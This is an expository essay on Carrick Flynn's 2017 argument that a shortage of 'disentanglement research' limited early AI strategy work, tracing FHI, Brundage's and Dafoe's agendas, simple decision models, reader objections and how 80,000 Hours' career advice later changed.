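# Disentanglement research and the claim that it was the bottleneck in early AI strategy

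## AI strategy as a field in 2017

Disentanglement research turns vague, interlocking questions in a young field into questions that other researchers can answer. Carrick Flynn coined the term in September 2017, when he managed the AI strategy programme at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), and argued that a shortage of such research was holding up most policy work on advanced AI. He defined AI strategy as the study of how humanity can best manage the move to a world with advanced AI. Researchers in the field focused mainly on transformative AI, meaning AI that would affect society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

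The field was so new that it was still pre-paradigmatic, meaning that the people in it had not yet agreed on its core concepts, questions and methods. They asked, for example, whether a few actors or many should control powerful AI systems, how open AI research should be, and how rival companies or states could avoid an arms race. These examples come from *Guide to working in AI policy and strategy* (June 2017), the best single overview of the field that year. Miles Brundage, a researcher at FHI, wrote it for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with a large social impact.

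### Strategy, safety and policy

Technical safety researchers try to build AI systems that reliably do what people want, while strategy researchers study the decisions of the people and institutions around those systems. In a talk, Dewey (2017), who ran grantmaking on advanced AI at the funder Open Philanthropy, distinguished misalignment risks, where a system fails to do what its users want, from strategic risks, which depend on how influential actors react to advanced AI. Bostrom (2017), the philosopher who directed FHI, likewise listed "scalable control" and AI governance as separate problems in his slides that January.

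Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. Suppose engineers find a safe way to build a powerful system, but the method makes the system slower or more expensive. A company that fears losing its lead has a reason not to use it. When Wiblin (2017), in *Miles Brundage on the world's desperate need for AI strategists*, asked which questions mattered most, Brundage chose this one. He sketched an arrangement in which developers who wanted the latest breakthroughs or computing power would have to submit to safety monitoring, though he said he had not fully worked out the idea. No laboratory experiment could have shown whether it would work among competing firms or governments.

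The boundary between AI strategy and AI policy was less clear. Brundage defined AI policy as the analysis and practice of societal decision-making about AI, choosing "societal" over "governmental" because companies and other bodies make such decisions too. He used "AI strategy" for the big-picture questions and placed most of them under "long-term AI policy". In his account, short-term policy covered problems society already faced: liability for driverless cars, modest job losses, algorithmic bias and automated surveillance. Long-term policy covered problems that would arise, or become much worse, only with far more capable systems. Brundage conceded that this distinction was not very solid, since the "long-term" problems might arise sooner than most people expected. A 2016 White House report had suggested that governments should do the same things today whatever their time horizon. Brundage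 thought this suggestion needed critical scrutiny. It mattered because, if it was right, ordinary near-term policy work would also have served long-term goals.

AI governance is a wider term for the norms, laws, institutions and processes that shape how AI is developed and used, and for the study of them. AI policy implementation is the work of getting governments, companies and NGOs to adopt policies and carry them out. In liability law, for example, a strategy researcher might study whether strict liability for AI accidents would make the arrival of transformative AI safer or more dangerous. A policy researcher would draft a workable rule, and someone in implementation would persuade a legislature to pass it.

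### People, organisations and money

Brundage estimated that less than 10% of work on AI policy dealt specifically with highly capable future systems. This was a rough judgement and not a count, but his list of places to do such work supports it. He called the list "nearly comprehensive", and it has eight entries:

- FHI's AI governance group, which appears under its later name, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), because 80,000 Hours revised the guide after 2017
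- Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which shares an entry with another Cambridge institute, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence
- the AI developers DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI
- the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a small think tank
- the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank with an AI programme
- Harvard's Belfer Center, which had recently started an initiative on AI and security

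Even this overstates the size of the field, because the three developers employed mostly engineers. Brundage was confident in recommending DeepMind and OpenAI only for roles in areas such as safety, security and policy. In his interview with Wiblin, he named one vacancy he particularly wanted filled, a policy research post at DeepMind. Later, 80,000 Hours estimated that perhaps 20 to 50 researchers worked full-time on technical safety, and that only a handful of people worked on strategic issues or on AI policy with a long-term perspective.

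FHI, Bostrom's institute for studying large-scale questions about humanity's future, was the centre of this small field. Its governance group included Flynn and the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who published his research agenda in 2018. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, had entered the field in 2015 as one of its few funders. By 2016 its staff put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10% or more. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious interventions to fund, so the organisation supported academic research, new institutions and the training of specialists, and let grantees who disagreed with one another pursue their own approaches.

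Total spending on AI safety roughly doubled to $3.3 million in 2015, according to Sebastian Farquhar's February 2017 article for AI Impacts, *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*. Farquhar put the 2016 total at about $6.6 million, weighted towards technical research. Strategy budgets grew by only about 20% that year, so if the figures are comparable, strategy's share of spending fell by around two-fifths. Some of that fall reflects higher salaries more than additional work, since several safety researchers had left non-profits and universities for DeepMind and OpenAI, which paid much more.

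There were also few ways into the field. Owen Cotton-Barratt, in an interview for the Future of Life Institute's *Optimizing AI Safety Research*, suggested new master's and doctoral courses to train people for strategy and policy. The same article explains that the benefits of technical research are easier to model mathematically than those of strategic work, which probably did not help strategy when donors compared the two. Newcomers also had difficulty reading up on the subject. Brundage told Wiblin that no single reference covered AI policy the way Bostrom's book covered AI safety, and that some current thinking circulated only in blog posts and internal Google Docs.

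### What researchers had written

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) examined how machines might come to far exceed human intelligence and why people might fail to control them. In the last chapter, which a reading-group post called *Superintelligence 29* summarises, he considered what people should do. He looked for projects that would be good across many scenarios and moral views and would respond well to extra effort. He identified two, strategic analysis and building up a body of capable people who could act on new information as it arrived.

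In January 2017, participants at a conference in Asilomar, California, produced a set of principles for AI research. They called for the benefits of AI to be spread widely, warned against an arms race, and urged caution about assuming any upper limit on what AI could do. Brundage welcomed the principles as a shared view of what to want and what to avoid, but saw a gap between them and practical action, since it was "not totally clear what any individual can do to stop an arms race".

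The most ambitious attempt to get from worries to policy was *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, a paper by Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn that FHI first issued in 2016. A desideratum is a quality that one would like a policy to have. To avoid defending one political philosophy, they looked for changes of direction that people of many persuasions should accept. The revised version, *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2018), calls this a "vector field" approach. Let *X* be the emphasis that someone now thinks the state should give to economic equality, and let *Y* be the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The task is to find a function *f* such that *f*<sub>*Y*</sub>(*X*) is the emphasis the same person should give to equality under *Y*. Perhaps *f* adds the same amount to everyone's *X*, or perhaps it changes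 which kinds of inequality matter. The method would be useless if every ideology needed a separate answer, because *f* would then be only a lookup table.

The authors thought they could find real patterns, and arranged them under four headings.

| Heading | What a good policy would secure |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Timely progress; working safety techniques; a way to stabilise the world if a failure of coordination threatens catastrophe; little chaos or conflict on the way |
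| Allocation | Some benefit for everyone who bears the risk; a small share of resources for the many values that cost little to satisfy; enough continuity to keep order |
| Population | No mistreatment of sentient digital minds; coordinated decisions about creating new beings |
| Process | Wisdom and technical understanding among those in charge; speed and decisiveness; rules that can adapt |

Voting illustrates how they reasoned. A digital mind could copy itself quickly, and its copies might share its political preferences. If each copy had one vote, whoever made the most copies could outvote everyone else. A democracy would have to deny some persons an equal vote, restrict the creation of new persons, or let those with the most money to spend on copying gain political power. They did not settle which was best, but they reduced a vague worry about "AI and democracy" to a choice among three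 options that a political theorist could work on.

Bostrom and colleagues wrote in the abstract of the paper's original version that concrete policy options would need additional work, and two years later they still left these to further research. Some of the desiderata also conflict, since timely progress and general caution may not be compatible, and a government that accepted all of them would still not know which bill to support. Brundage told Wiblin in June 2017 that the field was "still at the high level principles stage". He compared it with technical safety a few years earlier, when *Superintelligence* had supplied a vocabulary but nobody had yet written a concrete research agenda.

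Some work was more concrete. The Future of Humanity Institute's *FHI Quarterly Update July 2017* reported a survey in which hundreds of AI researchers had, in aggregate, given a 50% chance of high-level AI within 45 years. Standard survey methods were enough to collect these forecasts, but they were no help in deciding how a government should respond to them.

### Crucial considerations and sign uncertainty

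Strategy researchers had a particular reason to hesitate over such decisions. They might have missed a crucial consideration, which is a fact or argument that, if taken into account, would reverse or greatly change their priorities. *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy* (Bostrom, 2014) illustrates the idea with a hiker who has a map and compass and is busy with small adjustments, such as how much water to pour away to lighten the load. The hiker then notices that the magnet in the compass has come loose, which makes all the earlier navigation worthless.

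Bostrom suggested first settling the sign of an aim, meaning whether we want more or less of it, and leaving until later how much we could do about it. The sign can be surprisingly hard to establish. He found it very difficult to say whether faster economic growth was good on balance, because it might also hasten dangerous technology. By the same reasoning, he said, an Oxford administrator who made the computer science department run slightly better might make the world slightly worse.

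Sign uncertainty, or not knowing whether an action would do more good than harm, is common in AI policy. The blog post *What I want from long-termists* (2022) gives the standard example: slowing AI development in the United States to leave time for safety work might hand the lead to a less restrained project in China. Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, in a 2020 passage that Berger and Oehlsen quote, was also unsure about speeding AI up, which might make politics more cooperative through faster growth or might leave too little time to develop safeguards. Brundage warned that even discussing the problem could do harm, because stressing the strategic advantages of machine intelligence and saying too little about cooperation could make an arms race more likely.

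A small calculation shows why this uncertainty can favour research over action. Take a policy with a 55% chance of doing 100 units of good and a 45% chance of doing 100 units of harm. Its expected value, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is

0.55 × 100 − 0.45 × 100 = 10.

Now suppose researchers first find out whether the policy is good or harmful. If it is harmful, nobody adopts it and the result is zero. If it is good, the full 100 units follow. The expected value of this plan is 0.55 × 100 = 55, which is 45 more than the 10 units expected from acting immediately. Economists call this gain the value of information, and Effective Altruism Concepts' *The importance of crucial considerations* justifies the search for crucial considerations in those terms. Even a study that gets the sign right only three times out of four would raise the expected value from 10 to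 30. But the gain depends heavily on the odds being close. If the policy were 90% likely to be good, perfect research would raise the expected value only from 80 to 90.

The example assumes that researchers can answer the question and that waiting loses little. Let *q* be the chance that research settles the sign, and *k* the fraction of the stakes that remains when the research ends. If people go ahead anyway when the research fails, waiting is worth *k* × (10 + 45*q*), while acting at once is worth 10. If the research is certain to succeed, waiting is better unless the delay destroys more than about 82% of the stakes. With a one-in-ten chance of success, that threshold falls to about 31%.

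Bostrom's own talk gives grounds for doubting that *q* was high. He described "deliberation ladders", sequences of crucial considerations that point in opposite directions, using the example of whether to fund nanotechnology. The technology promises medicine and clean energy, which favors funding it, but it could also produce terrible weapons. Someone will build it anyway, and it is better that responsible people do, which favors funding it again. The responsible people are already ahead, though, and more money would only shorten the time to prepare. Yet nobody prepares seriously until a big project begins, which is a reason to begin early. After two more reversals, he saw no clear reason to think he had reached the top of the ladder. He advised avoiding hasty and irrevocable steps, investing in more analysis, and building society's capacity to deliberate well. He also recommended changing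 one's estimates less than each new argument seems to warrant, since another may follow.

As for *k*, Brundage wanted answers urgently because solutions could take a long time to implement, some questions were easier to handle before views and interests hardened, and nobody could rule out sudden advances in AI.

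## The 2017 claim and the first objections to it

On 27 September 2017, Flynn posted *Personal thoughts on careers in AI policy and strategy* on the Effective Altruism Forum, which serves a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good. He argued that a few people should work on the field's unclear questions while most others prepared to act on the answers. This division of labour allowed for both the urgency of the questions and the danger of careless policy work.

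Flynn had been FHI's main recruiter for more than a year and had met many talented people whom the field could not yet employ. He presented the post as his own best guess, not as FHI's position. Twelve people commented on drafts, including Brundage, Dafoe, Muehlhauser and his colleague Holden Karnofsky. Flynn thanked them without claiming their endorsement and described some of their disagreements in endnotes.

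### The steps of the argument

Flynn did not number his premises, but his argument has six steps:

1. The central questions of AI strategy are entangled and under-defined, and most existing research methods do not fit them.
2. Few people can untangle such questions, and recruiters cannot pick these people out in advance.
3. Untangling produces questions that other researchers can answer.
4. Their answers produce a strategic direction, and then concrete policies.
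5. Until then, most policy proposals are risky, because bad policies are hard to reverse.
6. Most people who want to help should therefore build up skills and influence, and wait.

Flynn's list of entangled questions overlapped with the one in Brundage's guide and added others, such as how to design institutions to govern advanced AI and how to make war between great powers less likely. Such questions depend on one another. For instance, whether a developer should publish its results depends partly on how close its rivals are, and publishing changes how close they are. One reviewer doubted that Flynn had chosen a good sample of important questions, but Flynn kept them.

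He based his claim that few people could do this work on personal experience. He had tried and failed, and had watched people he considered much more capable struggle too. He came to see disentanglement as a separate aptitude, like an aptitude for languages, that was only weakly connected to other talents. He could recognise good work once someone had finished it, but the only useful predictor he knew was a record of earlier success. This is weak evidence that the aptitude is rare, because so few people worked on such questions full-time that there would have been few successes even if it were fairly common.

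Flynn cited Bostrom as evidence that disentanglement leads to answerable questions, since Bostrom's sketches of the issues around advanced AI had already given other researchers something to work on. Flynn predicted that the research would go on to produce strategic direction and policy recommendations, which would make much more implementation work possible. Jade Leung, who reviewed a draft, noticed a missing stage between choosing a strategy and lobbying for it, in which someone has to compare the policies that might carry it out. A draft by Dafoe, which Flynn quoted in an endnote, did include that stage. Dafoe compared AI strategy to building a new city, where one group studies the price and strength of steel, another the rival interests of residents and developers, another the ideal master plan, and another the actual policies for building it.

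Flynn reported a wide consensus among his colleagues against proposing concrete policy too early. A legislature that has just passed a law at a group's request is unlikely to pass the opposite law soon afterwards, and an arms race is easier to start than to stop. He also did not trust ordinary political judgement in this area. He had heard thoughtful people tentatively argue that openness, antitrust law and public attention to AI's problems might be harmful, and that invasive surveillance and weaker cybersecurity might be useful. Flynn found these arguments very counter-intuitive, but if even a few were right, an experienced campaigner could easily push in the wrong direction. He therefore wanted to postpone questions such as whether to set up a national AI laboratory until the overall picture was clear.

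He made exceptions for three recommendations to governments: fund safety research, commit to a principle that AI should serve the common good, and avoid an arms race. He tentatively added joint research projects between governments, hosted by neutral countries and open to any country. In a comment that Flynn printed, Brundage wrote that such projects might leak information and politicise AI more than was desirable. He suggested that governments could instead subsidise existing developers that allowed inspections, though this would have drawbacks too. Their disagreement over the first specific measure against arms races, despite their general agreement on the subject, is some evidence for Flynn's view that detailed proposals were premature.

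Flynn wanted the people who waited to work toward influential positions in the meantime, because he thought there might be only a very narrow period in which a large number of skilled people would have to act. He recommended graduate school, jobs in technology companies and, above all, posts in government, especially the US federal government. He also wanted some specialists immediately, including experts on Chinese politics, international cooperation, forecasting and law. His advice to wait applied mainly to promoting particular policies.

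He also described a smaller shortage of managers and administrators, without whom it was hard to build research groups. FHI alone had four such posts to fill within months. In a comment posted as carrickflynn after FHI closed, he recalled that it had taken him 308 emails to get one small grant into the institute's account, after both the funder and the university had approved it. A reviewer of the 2017 post added that each shortage made the other harder to fix, because the field needed new institutions for strategy research, but nobody could know which ones to build before answering more of the basic questions.

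### What the research would look like

Flynn called disentanglement research a "squishy made-up term". He meant a type of research, like quantitative research, that people could do in any field. AI strategy was a field, like welfare economics, that needed a lot of it at an early stage. He considered Bostrom a model practitioner. When a reader asked which existing disciplines came closest, Flynn named very good analytic philosophy and saw similarities with the work of mathematicians, theoretical physicists and model builders. He also suggested Thomas Schelling in international relations, Ronald Coase in economics and, more tentatively, the physicist Richard Feynman.

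Flynn illustrates the idea with Schelling and Coase. Schelling treated nuclear deterrence as a kind of bargaining, which let strategists ask which threats an opponent would believe. Coase asked why firms exist if markets work so well, and answered that using a market has costs, which later economists could study and compare. Each turned a broad puzzle into questions that many other people could work on. But Flynn chose these examples with hindsight, and famous successes don't show how often such attempts fail.

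Flynn's best advice on method was to read around the area, find a topic and "do magic", so he asked two of his reviewers to be more specific. Leung suggested that a finished piece might be a conceptual model of one part of AI strategy, an analysis of the pressures on a few of the actors, or a breakdown of a possible future into hypotheses that do not overlap and together cover every case. For the question of how open AI research should be, a conceptual model would separate what developers control, such as what they publish and when, from what they do not, such as the price of computing power. It would then trace how each factor affects competitors, safety researchers and criminals. An economist could use ordinary methods to study one link in the model, such as how much a publication speeds up competitors. Ben Garfinkel, the other reviewer, gave an example of an entangled question, namely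 what paths AI development might plausibly take and how their policy implications differ.

Several readers still could not tell what the work involved. One searched the websites of FHI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a technical safety group, for "disentanglement" and found nothing. This reader wanted three examples, each summarized in one to three sentences, and a list of open questions. Lee Sharkey accepted the concept but thought it needed some clarification, and asked for examples from outside AI strategy.

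Flynn's comparison with Schelling and Coase partly meets Sharkey's request. Forum users later supplied more examples, and the EA Forum's *Disentanglement research*, a page that collects posts under the term, now includes projects on nuclear security and biosecurity. The complaint counts against Flynn's advice, because he asked readers to test their ability at a task he could not describe well. It does not refute his argument, since people can do a kind of research long before anyone names it.

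### A model of the bottleneck

A bottleneck is an input whose shortage limits output, so that adding more of the other inputs achieves little. Suppose that each clear policy direction provides useful work for 20 people, and that the field has two clear directions and 100 people ready to implement policy. The directions then provide 40 places. If nobody can do anything useful without a direction, the number of people doing useful work is the lesser of the two figures:

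min(40, 100) = 40.

The other 60 people have to wait. Recruiting 50 more implementers leaves output at min(40, 150) = 40. Finding one more direction raises the number of places to 60 and output to min(60, 100) = 60, so a researcher who clarifies a single direction adds as much as 20 people's work. Flynn meant this kind of effect when he wrote that progress in disentanglement would create jobs for dozens or hundreds of others.

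The result depends on assuming that people without a clear direction achieve nothing. In practice, they might improve a rule that would be useful however AI developed, or find out which proposals a ministry could carry out. Economists would say that implementers can partly substitute for clear directions. Two standard averages are convenient for modelling this. The geometric mean of 40 and 100, √(40 × 100) or about 63, allows a good deal of substitution. The harmonic mean, 2 × 40 × 100 / (40 + 100) or about 57, allows less.

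| How the two inputs combine | Output at the start | With 50 more implementers | With one more direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| No substitution (the lesser figure) | 40 | 40 | 60 |
| Some substitution (harmonic mean) | 57 | 63 | 75 |
| More substitution (geometric mean) | 63 | 77 | 77 |

Even in the bottom row, adding one direction raises output as much as adding 50 implementers, so Flynn could be right that disentanglers were extremely valuable. But adding those 50 implementers still raises output by more than a fifth. When some substitution is possible, the scarcity of clear directions does not by itself show that other people should wait.

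The model so far also leaves out harm. In the case without substitution, the 60 people without a direction might do policy work anyway, with an average effect of *h* each, where one person's well-directed work counts as 1. Total output is 40 + 60*h*. If *h* is −0.2, output falls to 28, and recruiting 50 more people lowers it to 18. If *h* is +0.1, output rises to 46, and recruiting 50 more raises it to 51. A bottleneck by itself implies only that extra implementers are useless. Flynn's advice to hold back also requires *h* to be negative, which is why the danger of premature action matters so much to his argument.

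### Objections to theorising first

Some reviewers questioned whether disentanglement was central to AI strategy. By Flynn's summary, they disagreed about how many well-defined questions remained and how much the answers would help produce sound policy. If many useful questions remained, a new researcher could simply answer one of them.

There were certainly some such questions. In his guide, Brundage asked how likely AI was to find weaknesses in computer systems more cheaply and reliably than people could, and what might limit the damage. In an appendix, Nick Beckstead, who researched and funded work on AI at Open Philanthropy, listed three questions he wanted answered as soon as possible. One, which forecasters could start on at once, was which milestones would best track progress towards transformative AI, and how likely each was within 5, 10 and 15 years. The other two were closer to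 what Flynn had in mind: how to make sure people deploy very broadly capable systems safely, and how companies, governments and researchers should respond to each of the most plausible scenarios.

Flynn's best reply is that answers to the clear questions might not settle what to do. A reliable forecast that AI would soon find software flaws cheaply would make cybersecurity more urgent, but it would not settle whether governments should encourage or restrict the publication of AI research. The disagreement is therefore one of degree, about how useful one more forecast would be compared with one more conceptual model, and nobody had measured the value of either.

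A reader with experience of medicine objected to the method itself. The reader argued that AI strategy depends on governments, companies and academic communities, which people may understand better through observation and experience than through theory. The reader thought that if ten clever outsiders wrote a neat set of hypotheses about the medical establishment, someone who had worked in it for years could refute them within minutes. The reader therefore recommended that people who wanted to contribute work in the relevant institutions, on less important problems if necessary, and learn how those institutions operate.

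Brundage had made a similar point about government, that much of the knowledge about who the key people are and which issues are politically possible is held by those who do the work and is not in books. In Flynn's defence, practical experience helps less with institutions that do not yet exist, or with AI systems unlike any that officials have dealt with. Flynn and his critic recommended the same jobs, but Flynn saw a government post mainly as a place from which to act later, while the critic saw it as a source of the missing knowledge. If the critic was right, the people Flynn asked to wait could have been helping to clear the bottleneck.

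Other readers questioned how Flynn proposed to find disentanglers. He advised people to choose a difficult question, try to make progress on it, and send in the result if it went well. Beckstead had suggested spending 50 to 500 hours on such a test. One reader pointed out that Flynn had made people aware of the problem and discouraged them from helping in the same post. This reader proposed a short essay test instead. Since Flynn thought good work was easy to recognise, graders could reject most entries after a paragraph or two.

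Some invented figures illustrate how much time this might save. If one person in 100 has the aptitude and everyone takes a 100-hour test, finding that person takes 10,000 hours. Now suppose that all 100 first spend four hours on an essay, and only the best ten take the long test. The total falls to 1,400 hours. If the right person has an 80% chance of being among those ten, that averages 1,750 hours for each disentangler found. Not knowing in advance who has the talent is a much smaller problem if a short test can narrow the search.

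Flynn also hoped that strategy researchers would gather in one or a few groups. A reader who preferred less centralisation argued that if many people developed their own ways of thinking and still recommended the same action, their agreement would be good evidence for it. The reader added that respect for a few famous thinkers, and constant reminders of the problem's urgency, might make newcomers less creative. The same reader asked why effective altruists were trying to work out AI strategy by themselves instead of inviting historians, economists and other experts to join them. Flynn did want outside expertise, but he mostly asked people to come and work in the field, which is a much bigger commitment than attending a workshop.

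### Objections to waiting

Two readers described AI strategy as full of "wicked problems", a planning theory term for problems with no agreed definition and no point at which anyone can declare them solved. If so, confidence in most recommendations will always be fairly low, and past some point further research is not worth the effort. Another reader wondered whether the bottleneck would ever go away and, if it did, whether disentanglement would have made policy goals clear enough. In some areas, effective action might be possible for only one to five years.

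Flynn could reply that he did not need complete clarity. He wrote that even a little progress could have "massive multiplicative effects", and in the model above a single new direction raises output by half. But he also advised waiting on most policy questions until "the overall strategic picture is clear", which is a much more demanding standard. The value of a little progress is a good reason both to fund the research and to act on each clear direction without waiting for the whole picture.

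The most detailed reply to Flynn came from a reader who claimed inside knowledge of the policy world. This reader agreed with most of the post but not with the consensus against early action. China had published a national AI strategy a few months before, President Putin had just spoken about AI's strategic importance, and Washington think tanks were starting to hire. The reader argued that if AI strategists said nothing, governments would still make policy, but with less thought. In the reader's view, those who spoke first would gain lasting influence and decide whether politicians first saw AI as a safety problem or as a source of military advantage.

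This objection uses Flynn's own premise that policies are hard to reverse. He took it as a reason to fear early action, but it applies equally to policies that other people adopt while strategists wait. He would have to reply that a role in policy decisions is of little use to someone who does not know what to ask for, and that a mistaken proposal from a trusted expert may do more harm than saying nothing. Brundage suggested some middle ground when he told Wiblin that governments would benefit from having AI experts on staff, whatever policy they later chose. For the longer term, he too worried that governments might make an arms race worse if they rushed to take the lead.

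The formula from the previous section can combine these objections. Waiting is worth *k* × (10 + 45*q*), where *q* is the chance that research settles whether a policy is good and *k* is the fraction of the stakes that remains afterwards. Acting at once is worth 10. Wicked problems lower *q*, and rival policymakers lower *k*. If *q* is 0.2 and delay destroys half of the stakes, waiting is worth 0.5 × (10 + 9) = 9.5, slightly less than acting at once. If *q* is 0.3, waiting is worth 11.75, which is more than acting at once. The critics could therefore be right even if research was useful, as long as it was fairly unlikely to succeed in time.

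Action can also produce knowledge. One reader suggested that it might be better to start, watch what happened and adjust. The reader with inside knowledge added that other people can criticise and improve a published proposal, and that early mistakes are less severe. The model of the bottleneck can include this effect. If the 60 people without a direction do modest policy work and together discover one new direction, output rises from 40 to 60, just as it would if a disentangler had found it.

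This kind of learning works only if results appear quickly and people can undo their mistakes. It suits a reporting rule, which officials can adjust every year, but not an arms race. The reader who argued for early, reversible mistakes admitted that it may be hard to know beforehand which actions are reversible, and proposed research on that question. The question is much narrower than those on Flynn's list, and an answer would have helped identify policies that people could safely try at once.

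### Later versions of the claim

Siebe Rozendal, Justin Shovelain and David Kristoffersson made a fuller case for the same view in *A case for strategy research* (June 2019), which concerned existential risks in general. They argued that the value of each type of research depends on how mature a field is, and that a field at an early stage needs disentanglement. Flynn had explained the bottleneck largely by how few people have a talent for disentanglement. If the bottleneck instead comes from a field's immaturity, Flynn's diagnosis could have been correct in 2017 but no longer correct a few years later.

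80,000 Hours changed its advice over the same period. In his June 2017 guide, Brundage recommended that people with research experience consider research ahead of advocacy, since there were few good proposals to advocate. He expected that putting long-term policy into practice would not become especially important for years.

80,000 Hours had adopted Flynn's term by November 2021, when a copy of its career review *Long-term AI policy strategy research and implementation* appeared on the forum. 80,000 Hours wrote that nobody had formalised the key questions, so the field needed disentanglement research before other researchers could make headway. It added that, until recently, researchers had found it very hard to enter the field unless they could quickly become one of its top 30 or so people, but it thought that policy positions "could absorb hundreds of people".

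80,000 Hours wanted those hundreds of people to spend their first few years studying the issues, learning how government works and meeting the key people, which they could do even if clear directions were as scarce as Flynn had thought. It didn't want them to push for a specific proposal in that time, and cited the unilateralist's curse: when many well-meaning people can each act alone, the one who most overestimates a plan's benefits may go ahead even if everyone else can see that it is harmful. This is close to Flynn's own advice to prepare and wait, but 80,000 Hours was far more confident that there were enough places to do so.

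After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, governments became much more interested in AI. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours thought that parts of the field "may be coalescing around some ideas", although there was still no roadmap and few public proposals were ready for governments to adopt. Several experts had warned its staff that a lot of research on AI governance might prove useless. 80,000 Hours also covered lobbying, independent audits of AI companies and work inside those companies, and it encouraged people to help develop concrete policies. It still saw a shortage of usable ideas but no longer treated this as a reason for most people to stay out of policy work. By 2026, AI governance and policy came first in its website's list of AI-focused careers.

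Flynn later became a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, according to his Brookings profile. His 2017 post is now labeled "No longer endorsed", with no date or reason, so it is unclear whether he rejects the diagnosis, the career advice or both. He wrote at the time that he would not be surprised if his views changed. Three years later, a reader asked him for an updated assessment of the bottleneck, but his comments on the forum include no reply.

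## The research agenda of 2018 and its successors

Flynn had told his readers to expect a broad research agenda from FHI. Dafoe had written a first draft in July 2017, two months before Flynn's post, and version 1.0 followed on 27 August 2018. *AI Governance* (Dafoe, 2018) set out, in about 50 pages, the questions that could prove pivotal as AI became more powerful. Dafoe defined AI governance almost exactly as Flynn had defined AI strategy, so the subject was essentially the same under a new name. The agenda was the most direct attempt to sort out in writing the questions that Flynn had called entangled.

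### How Dafoe divided the field

In the published agenda, Dafoe kept his comparison with building a city but dropped policy, one of the four parts in the draft that Flynn had quoted. He gave no reason for this. He now called the other three parts the technical landscape (the steel), AI politics (the rival interests) and AI ideal governance (the master plan).

Research on the technical landscape covers what AI systems might become able to do, how fast they are improving and how hard it is to make them safe. Dafoe first asked whether AI might suddenly improve at almost everything at once, because other questions depended on the answer. If it did, there would be little point in studying which abilities would arrive first.

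He was at his clearest on safety. Researchers held many unstated views about how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe, and Dafoe expressed these views as an extra cost. Take a system that costs $1 billion to develop. If safety is easy, preventing a catastrophe adds $10 million to $100 million. If it is moderately hard, it adds up to another $1 billion, and if it is very hard, it adds more than that. For the middle case, he listed four views about whether developers would pay:

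- They already have good commercial reasons to.
- They will have such reasons after a few accidents lead to lawsuits, regulation or pressure from customers.
- They will never have quite the right incentives, but humanity will muddle through, as it has with nuclear weapons.
- Competition, overconfidence and the desire for power will stop them from taking enough care.

A government that accepts the first view can largely leave developers alone, while one that accepts the last may have to step in before any accident happens. This is disentanglement in Flynn's sense because it splits a vague disagreement about difficulty into two narrower ones, one about cost and one about incentives. But Dafoe did not estimate the cost, and he included "we don't know" among the possible answers.

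AI politics covers domestic politics, the world economy and international security. Dafoe asked, for example, whether autonomous weapons would let a dictator crush opposition without needing the consent of army officers, who have sometimes refused to take part. He also asked whether countries would start protecting their AI companies as national champions.

In the part of the agenda on ideal governance, he asked what people would choose to build if they could cooperate. He saw a tension between autonomy and security, which might require central control of AI development or extensive surveillance. He called ideal governance the least developed part of the agenda and of the whole field.

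Dafoe deliberately did not rank his questions. He thought the research community should do a vast range of work and individuals should choose according to their skills and interests. In 80,000 Hours' *Allan Dafoe on trying to prepare the world*, he also discouraged newcomers from hunting for the single most valuable problem. Flynn, by contrast, had warned that most people, however talented, would find it hard to contribute directly.

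The agenda contains a useful test of whether a question is ready for research. Dafoe considered a question more tractable if a researcher could describe a well-defined way to study it, work on it in isolation, or reduce it to matters of fact. Many of his own questions fail this test. Nobody can study humanity's common values in isolation, and he offered no method for finding them. Even the term "transformative AI" was unsettled. Dafoe used it for effects smaller than those of the Industrial Revolution, partly so that his colleagues could learn from the wider debate about AI.

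Policy returned as a fourth part in Dafoe's 2019 slides, *AI Strategy, Policy, and Governance*, where he described it as turning long-term goals into concrete near-term actions. His example was the "windfall clause", under which a company promises to share any profits above a very high threshold, such as $1 trillion a year, with all of humanity. The promise costs almost nothing while such profits remain unlikely. Flynn was one of the five people working on the proposal, so he was helping to design a specific measure within about two years of advising most people to wait. However, the proposal fits one of the exceptions he made in 2017, the principle that AI should serve the common good.

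### What happened to three of the questions

Dafoe asked how the public would react to AI and which reactions might lead to hasty regulation, because public reactions had changed technology policy before. American intelligence agencies knew about Soviet progress towards the Sputnik satellite before its launch in 1957, and President Eisenhower's administration tried to persuade people that the satellite was not significant. Within months, public alarm had pushed the United States into creating the research agency now called DARPA.

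In opinion surveys, Baobao Zhang and Dafoe asked people how far they trusted various organisations to manage AI in the public interest, and whether they supported developing it. Dafoe reported that concern was more common among women, poorer people, people with less education and people without computer science experience. In April 2023 GovAI published preliminary results from a survey of more than 13,000 people in 11 countries, in which an overwhelming majority in Europe and the United States wanted AI to be managed carefully.

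These surveys cover only part of what Dafoe wanted to know, because they measure opinion at one time and he also wanted to anticipate how it would change after a shock like Sputnik. He had suggested describing possible events to respondents, or studying groups that had already lost jobs to automation or lived under new forms of surveillance. Both would be ordinary social science that doesn't require the rare talent Flynn was looking for.

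Another group of questions concerned government control. Dafoe asked when a state would or should take charge of AI research, close it to outsiders or treat it as a matter of national security, and what legal tools it could use. Sophie-Charlotte Fischer, Leung, Cullen O'Keefe and Dafoe took up the part about tools and split it into four questions:

- What influence does the US government have over AI companies?
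- What influence do the companies have over the government?
- How would each side use its influence as AI develops in different ways?
- How does the United States compare with other countries?

A lawyer can answer much of the question about government influence by reading statutes. GovAI's work in 2019 also covered one such legal tool, export controls. Flynn had predicted this kind of progress, in which a broad question becomes several that specialists can research. But a list of legal powers does not show when a government will use them or when it should.

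The question of international control was harder. Dafoe described four possible international bodies, in order of increasing strength. The first would only set safety standards, which he thought was feasible and almost certainly worth pursuing. The second would check compliance and authorise sanctions, the third could enforce the rules itself, and the fourth would run AI development as a global monopoly. He also listed six conditions that make international agreements more likely, and judged that AI looked unpromising on four of them, including how easily outsiders could verify compliance.

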